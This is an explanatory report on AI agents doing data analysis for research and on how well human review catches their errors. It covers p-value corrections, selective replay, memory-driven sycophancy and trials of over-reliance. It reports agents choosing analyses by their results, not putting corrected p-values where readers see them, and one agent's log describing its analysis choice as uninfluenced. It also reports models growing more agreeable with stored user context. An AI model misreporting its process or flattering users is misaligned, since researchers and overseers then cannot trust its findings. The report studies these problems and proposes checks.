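Agents can record every model they fit, which people rarely do. This log should also include the researcher's requests and the result on the screen when they made each one. In the opening example, a reader would see that both requests followed unwelcome results.

Researchers may be tempted to use the log to correct the p-value. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. In one analysis of minimum wages and employment, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and used a related method to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant.

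Gunsilius and colleagues explain that this correction is unreliable because it is valid only if the list contains every analysis the agent might have reported, including those it would have tried if the data had looked different. When they reran the agent on random parts of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests. Its list of 26 was therefore too short to guarantee a valid result, though correcting for those 26 tests was enough to eliminate a finding that might be real.

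Agents also don't put these corrections where readers will notice them. In the simulations with no real effects, they never returned the corrected p-value as their main finding.

#### The same scrutiny for every result

The team can agree on a list of checks and apply them to every result, welcome or not. If the researcher would ask about pilot trials when the ratio is 0.97, she should also ask when it is 0.86. A colleague who doesn't know which treatment looks better could decide which trials to exclude.

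Asking an agent to be as critical as possible can make it doubt real effects. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model fixed summaries of results and varied only the request. When the data contained a genuine effect, the model doubted it in 29 of 30 reports if told to look only for weaknesses, and in none if given a neutral request. A team that uses the harsh prompt only on results it dislikes can therefore dismiss almost any of them, even when the effect is real.

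The opposite prompt, which asked for the strongest positive case, rarely led the model to claim an effect that didn't exist. But when the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 reports drew the wrong conclusion, mostly by treating a lack of evidence as good evidence of no effect. Another AI model judged the reports. The experiment didn't test whether equal scrutiny makes a research team's conclusions more accurate, though that is a reasonable inference.

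#### Reporting all the reasonable analyses

A team can run all the reasonable analyses and show the range of results, instead of choosing one. This used to take a lot of work, but an agent run in the forking paths study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing such a range for AI-generated analyses, along with every prompt.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is within that range, which they call the *m-value*:

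**m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result this low or lower, share with a result this high or higher)**

If 1% of the reasonable analyses give a risk ratio of 0.86 or lower, the m-value is 0.02. The m-value concerns how much a result could vary with a different analysis, rather than with different data as the p-value does. Human teams had reported 897 analyses on the immigration question, and 13.5% of these had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had picked at random from the agents' analyses, the figure would have been about 5%.

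This doesn't prove that the human teams picked results they liked, because the m-value depends on which analyses are in the comparison. Adding agents with extreme views can make an extreme result look ordinary. If the other analyses leave out Eastern Europe, a sound analysis that includes it can look strange. The typical answer also isn't necessarily the right one. The number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving measure different things, and the team should decide which one its question is about.

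#### Selective replay

Gunsilius and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. It takes advantage of the fact that software, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. The steps are:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis, with its code and p-value.
2. Software draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the same code on each. It sorts the samples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original and those where it is higher.
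3. A fresh copy of the agent gets the original prompt and one of these samples. It chooses its own analysis, and only then learns what the original was and judges whether the two match. Other copies do the same with the other samples.
4. The researchers compare how often the copies chose the original analysis in each group and correct the p-value.

If *t* is the share of matches where the original analysis looked at least as good, and *b* is the share where it looked worse, then:

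**corrected p = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·b)**

In one test, GPT-6-Luna had to find a compelling result for a pro-immigration think tank. It reported that countries with more immigrants had less support for helping the unemployed (p = 0.0123). In its log, it described the other statistical models it tried as a check that had not influenced its choice. But copies of the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 samples (15.8%) when that analysis looked at least as good as the others, and in 32 of 500 (6.4%) when it looked worse.

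If there were no real link, about 1.2% of datasets would give a p-value this low. The agent is more likely to report the analysis on those datasets, so they make up about 3.0% of the datasets on which it would do so, and the corrected p-value is 0.030. If the agent were equally likely to report the analysis on all the other datasets, the p-value would not change.

In the simulations with no real effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test planned in advance. Writing a good plan in advance is therefore still better when the team can do so.

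The method needs hundreds or thousands of agent runs and enough independent data to draw smaller samples from. It fails when the agent rarely makes the same choice twice. In 19 of 99 simulated studies, no copy of the agent chose the original analysis.

The main problem for a correction loop is that selective replay requires a prompt that stays the same and doesn't depend on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues explicitly exclude feedback that a person gives after seeing intermediate results. Selective replay can correct for an agent's choices because software can rerun the agent. It can't correct for the lead researcher's choices, because software can't rerun her to find out whether she would have questioned the pilot trials if the first ratio had been 0.86.

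### When the assistant remembers what its user believes

Stored preferences could make this kind of steering automatic. On The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou argue that an assistant that learns how a researcher thinks may start choosing evidence and counterarguments to suit that researcher. Searching the literature wouldn't necessarily help, because the assistant could word its searches around the researcher's assumptions.

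Evidence supports part of this concern. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to compare models with and without context about the user. Context often made models more agreeable, though the effect varied between models. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it from the conversations.

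These studies measured agreement and how far a model adopts the user's perspective. Nobody seems to have measured whether months of stored preferences change the estimates or conclusions of a data analysis. The experiments with stated beliefs are the closest evidence, and newer agents mostly ignored those beliefs. But the beliefs were stated in a paragraph about immigration, which is very different from a long record of which results a researcher questioned and which they accepted.

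A team can test whether stored memories are steering an analysis toward the expected result by running the same question with and without them, then comparing the sources, estimates and conclusions. Staiman and Zhou also suggest asking the question before revealing the preferred answer, and separating preferences about format from beliefs about the subject.

If the lead researcher's request to drop pilot trials is stored as a rule, the system will apply it to every later analysis, and nobody will remember that she made the request because she disliked a result. The team should therefore record, for each rule, whether its author had already seen the result it would change. If so, the team should report the result both with and without the rule.

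## Whether human review lowers the error rate, and when reviewers accept wrong findings

The heart failure team has to test its reviewers to find out whether they make the results more accurate, even if it places its checks well, stores its corrections carefully and reports every analysis it tried.

### How to test a loop

A good test compares three ways of extracting the same data: by AI alone, by people without AI, and by people who review and correct the AI system's output as they normally would. Someone then marks all three sets of results against a *reference standard*, a set of answers that the team treats as correct.

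The reference standard has to come from people who haven't seen any of the three tables. If the reviewer who corrects the table also decides which answers are right, the corrected table will get a perfect score. It is safer to have two other people read the papers separately, settle their disagreements, and then mark the three tables without knowing which is which. Each extractor or reviewer should see each paper only once, because someone who has already found a count by hand will remember it when the AI system proposes a different one.

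The team should then check how review changed individual values. Suppose the AI system gets 940 of 1,000 values right, and 955 are right after review.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| AI system was right | 930 | 10 |
| AI system was wrong | 25 | 35 |

These reviewers fixed 25 errors and added 10, a net reduction of 15, so they need to be more careful about overruling the system. A group that fixed 15 and added none would have the same net reduction but would need to catch more of the system's errors.

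Many studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't, but never test the AI alone. Their results can help a team decide whether to adopt a tool, but can't show whether human review improves the tool's output. Suppose AI output is 91% accurate after review, and people working without AI are 89% accurate. Review reduced the AI's errors by 40% if its unreviewed output was 85% accurate, but increased them by half if that output was 94% accurate.

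### Tests on data extraction

The 91% and 89% figures come from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), which compared two methods within six systematic reviews already under way. With the first method, people extracted the data from 63 studies by hand. With the second, a model extracted the data and a person checked it. The assessors didn't know which method had produced which answer.

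Across 9,341 data elements, the AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human-only method 89.0%, a difference of about 190 errors. The major error rate was 2.5% with AI assistance and 2.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The most frequent mistake with both methods was missing a value. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

This is good evidence that checking a model's extraction can be about as accurate as extracting by hand, and faster. But the comparison had no AI-alone arm, so we can't tell how much the checking contributed. It also used only Claude models from 2023 and 2024 (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet).

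*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study of LEADS, which the team built by training the small open model Mistral-7B on medical literature. Two medical researchers each extracted data from 90 trial papers, seeing LEADS's answers half of the time. Their accuracy was 0.85 with LEADS and 0.80 without it, and the average task took 83 seconds instead of 114.

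In a separate test, LEADS alone got about 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results right. The items were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two researchers fixed many of its errors. The same group had earlier piloted a system called TrialMind. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI help in that pilot raised extraction accuracy by 23.5% and cut the time by 63.4%.

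#### Patient records

Medical researchers also extract data from patients' records, a task called *chart review*. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran all three arms on the records of 91 people who had had a lens implanted in an eye. The system, based on GPT-4o, found details such as the type of lens and any complications three months later. Three clinical reviewers had agreed on the reference answers.

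The system alone was 94.25% accurate, and a clinician working by hand was 82.28% accurate. When a clinician checked the system's output against the records, accuracy rose to 97.07%, which cut the system's error rate by about half. The review took 8.8 minutes per patient, compared with 25.2 minutes by hand and 80 seconds for the system alone.

This is the most direct evidence here that human review can improve a system that is already better than people. However, the study doesn't report how many correct values the clinician changed to wrong ones. The result would fit a reviewer who fixed half of the errors and introduced none, or one who fixed two thirds of the errors but made 1% of the correct values wrong. If the hospital switched to a model that was 99% accurate, the first reviewer would halve the errors again, but the second would increase them by about a third.

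In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026), Neuse, Janssen and colleagues had two residents, a fellow and a medical student each review 20 patients' charts, ten by hand and ten by correcting the output of Google's open model MedGemma 3. The reviewers got 142 of 207 values right by hand (69%) and 185 of 207 when correcting the model's output (89%). The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

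The model alone scored 69.3% in a separate test, 20 points lower than with human review. The difference may not be entirely due to the reviewers, because the separate test used a different mix of variables, including three for which the model found nothing and scored zero. Some of the apparent errors may also be differences of judgement, since a single clinician wrote the reference answers and independent annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

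The interface also didn't show reviewers values the model had missed, so they couldn't add them. A team could easily copy this limitation by accident. In the heart failure review, that would mean showing reviewers every count the system had found but hiding the empty cells.

| Source of the data | People alone | AI alone | AI output after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in six systematic reviews | 89.0% | Not measured | 91.0% |
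| Trial papers, with LEADS | 80% | Measured on other items | 85% |
| Records of eye surgery | 82.3% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Records of bowel disease | 68% | Measured on other variables | 89% |

People did better with AI in every row, but the table can show what the review added to the AI's accuracy in only one.

#### Newer models

None of these studies used a current leading model. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol, published in June without results, for a trial of a somewhat newer model. One team will extract data from 100 children's trials by hand, and another will check the output of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

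An adjudicator will look up the right answer only where the two teams disagree, so nobody will find the mistakes that both teams make. These mistakes would make both methods look more accurate than they are, but wouldn't change the difference in accuracy between the methods.

Until such results appear, teams using current models should be cautious about relying on the older figures, because the same review can help less when the model makes fewer mistakes.

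### People and AI against the better of the two

There is much more evidence on human-AI teams in general. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured differences in standard deviations to pool tasks with different scoring systems.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. An organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better, on average, to use the stronger one alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this loss didn't appear when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023.

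The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One research group's experiments show both cases. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

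Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can't spot fake hotel reviews, for example, has no good basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to overrule. If they are right, human review will become less useful for any task where models outperform the reviewers, unless the reviewers have evidence the model lacks.

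#### The 2026 update

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first analysis, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

The second figure rests on only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that included the AI working alone, and studies that measure the AI alone may differ from the rest. Both figures also mix speed, accuracy and quality, so neither is an error rate. People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although that finding is exploratory.

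The new analysis was itself AI-assisted. AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers audited 30 papers at each step, and a second agent, from a different family of models, checked a larger sample. The researchers acknowledge that their audits were small and that different models can make the same mistakes. The agreement with the 2024 results, which people extracted, is reassuring, but it isn't a test of the new pipeline's accuracy.

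#### Learning from feedback

Many of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although this estimate was also consistent with no gain. No study assigned some people to get feedback and others to get none, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

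At present, a reviewer who approves a wrong admission count usually never finds out. A research team could easily show reviewers, after each test, which errors they missed and which correct values they made wrong, along with the passages that settled each case.

#### Conversation and one-way advice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71%. Working with GPT-4o turned a wrong answer into a right one on an estimated 29% of questions, and a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6%. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

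Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% by itself, helped people on average. People improved on questions that the models couldn't solve alone, so they weren't simply copying the models' answers.

The results were very different in a second dataset, in which 1,621 people could see an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Overall, people with the advice got only 21% to 38% of the improvement they could have had by always choosing the better answer.

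Being able to question the AI may have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the two datasets also differ in their participants, tasks and AI systems. A reviewer's repeated questions can also lead a model to change a correct answer.

Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI overlapped only partly with skill at working alone. The person who extracts data most accurately by hand may not be the best reviewer of a model's extraction, so a team should choose reviewers by how well they review.

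### When reviewers accept wrong findings

Average accuracy can rise even if reviewers accept nearly all of the AI's errors. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI output that a reasonable check would have shown to be wrong. Researchers measure it by planting errors and counting how many people notice them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the patients. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the suggestions.

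Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six patients. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores for those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial had no group of physicians who got the same wrong suggestions from a colleague or a textbook. Such a group might have followed them just as often, so the result may be an effect of false information in general rather than automation bias. All the physicians had AI training, so the trial can show that trained physicians are vulnerable but not whether the training helped.

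#### The same error from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this objection with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were right. From the list, the teacher could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an algorithm had.

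When the proposed mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an algorithm's. After adjustment, the algorithm label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the teachers' marks were off by 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 points with the algorithm label, a difference that could be due to chance.

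The objection is therefore largely right, at least for this task. When the proposed mark was three points off, teachers gave marks that were still well away from the fair one, whoever had supposedly proposed it, even though they had the answer key. Labelling the proposal as AI-generated made the errors somewhat worse, but only in one direction. Teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology seemed to defer most to the harsh algorithm, but the differences between these groups are uncertain.

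The right remedy depends on why reviewers approve wrong numbers. Making them more suspicious of AI won't help much if the problem is that they see a proposed answer before forming their own, since they might accept a colleague's mistake the same way. Having them extract a sample of values before the system shows its answers would avoid this, but it would take up some of the time the system saves.

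#### A system that earns trust and then fails

Reviewers may be most likely to accept wrong findings after a system has been right for a while. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

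The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to such advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

#### Physicians who didn't learn from the results

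In all of these experiments, people judged each case without finding out whether they were right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told physicians the outcome of every case. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictional drug to each of 60 fictional patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

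The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the right answer was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment choices produced misleading evidence. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others. A physician who compared only the number of recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right. To detect the error, the physician would have had to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

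In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when the correct rating was zero.

Similarly, if reviewers in a research loop check only the papers without a "high confidence" label, the label can seem reliable because no one looks for errors in the papers that have it. Auditing a random sample that includes labelled papers tests whether the label is reliable.

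In this deliberately simple experiment, the physicians knew nothing about the patients except the AI's label, and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. An earlier study by the same group found the same pattern in members of the public, even though the classification was not presented as an AI's. This pattern, too, may therefore have less to do with AI than with how people treat any label.

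#### Warnings

One simple remedy is to warn people that the AI can make errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this in an experiment where participants classified samples with the help of an AI that gave some wrong advice. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. Among people who noticed errors, both groups gave similar estimates of how common they were, at 24% with the warning and 20% without it.

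The paper concludes that people adopt less of the AI's bias when they are warned. But noticing that a system makes mistakes is easier than finding the wrong value. A reviewer who saw a warning on every page of the heart failure table would still not know which two counts the system had swapped.

### When reviewers ignore good advice

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 physicians. Those with access to the model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

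The physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that could have done much better than they did. Some may have ignored good answers. Others may have asked questions that didn't get the model's best answer, so the result isn't purely a measure of distrust.

A radiology experiment gives clearer evidence of under-use. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two sources. When a person and an AI have looked at the same image, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

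Reviewers who rely too little on an AI system can reject correct findings. In the study of eye surgery records, the system was right in 78% of the cases where it disagreed with the first human review about a complication.

The team should measure both how often reviewers accept wrong values and how often they overrule right ones. A test that contains only planted errors measures just the first, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test should also include right values that look suspicious, such as an unusually high admission count from a trial of very ill patients, to see whether reviewers leave them alone.

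Telling all reviewers to be more sceptical may reduce over-reliance on the system but make under-use worse. Requiring them to open the cited page addresses both problems, because they can then check whether the system is right.

### How far these experiments apply to research

Most of this evidence comes from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that the studies concentrated on interpreting diagnostic tests and usually measured short-term task performance.

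Research reviewers have some advantages over the people in these experiments. Someone checking an admission count can usually find it in the trial paper, whereas a physician diagnosing a fictional patient can't look up the true diagnosis. Reviewers can also take more time, ask a colleague or run the analysis again. These advantages should make it easier to reject a wrong value, if reviewers use them.

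Other differences, however, make errors harder to catch in research than in the experiments. In the experiments, the AI was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that tested over-reliance, or in every case for the Greek teachers. If only one value in 100 is wrong, reviewers may check several papers without finding an error and understandably stop looking closely. Research errors can also be much harder to see than a wrong mark beside an answer key. Even with an audit agent, the typical machine-learning researcher in the DiscoveryAgent study missed about 90% of the planted errors.

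Teams therefore shouldn't use the exact percentages from these trials in their calculations. It is safer to assume that expertise, training and good intentions don't keep reviewers from accepting wrong findings, and to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch in the team's own work.

### Producing more and understanding less

A loop can pass all of these tests and still leave researchers understanding their subject less well. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue in "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (*Nature*, 2024) that AI could lead to a phase of science in which researchers produce more but understand less.

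They describe three illusions. Researchers may believe they understand something more deeply than they do because an AI system has explained it well. They may think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. And they may treat an AI system as if it had no point of view, although its training data and its makers' choices give it one.

In the heart failure review, a researcher who extracts the data by hand learns that some trials count every night in hospital as an admission, that others exclude patients who died, and that one clinic telephoned its comparison group every week. Someone who approves 30 rows of a finished table may learn none of this and, even if the table is completely accurate, would be less likely to realise that the weekly calls might explain why one trial found no benefit.

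The argument was mainly a warning, and direct evidence is still limited. Some of the experiments above fit the first illusion. In the second drug experiment, the physicians watched 60 patients and came to believe that a drug with no effect worked. In the experiment on warnings, people who accepted more of the AI's wrong advice also tended to rate its suggestions as more helpful. Reviewers' opinions of how useful a feedback loop is are therefore a poor basis for judging it.

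Some evidence also suggests that people lose skills after they start using AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28% of these examinations before their centres introduced AI and in about 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the decline. The result also may not apply to reviewing research, because searching a live image for growths is very different from reading a trial paper.

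Evidence on the long-term effects for researchers is harder to find. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 results don't show how working with AI affects learning or the skills people retain. A team can collect some evidence by having each reviewer extract data from a few papers without AI every six months. If the reviewers' accuracy falls, they are probably also getting worse at noticing the system's mistakes.

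Unchecked findings can accumulate even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose a team used to produce 10 estimates a month and checked all of them. With AI, it produces 100 and checks 30. Its reviewers check three times as many as before, but 70 unchecked estimates now go out each month. The team should record that number alongside its error rate and label the unchecked estimates for readers.
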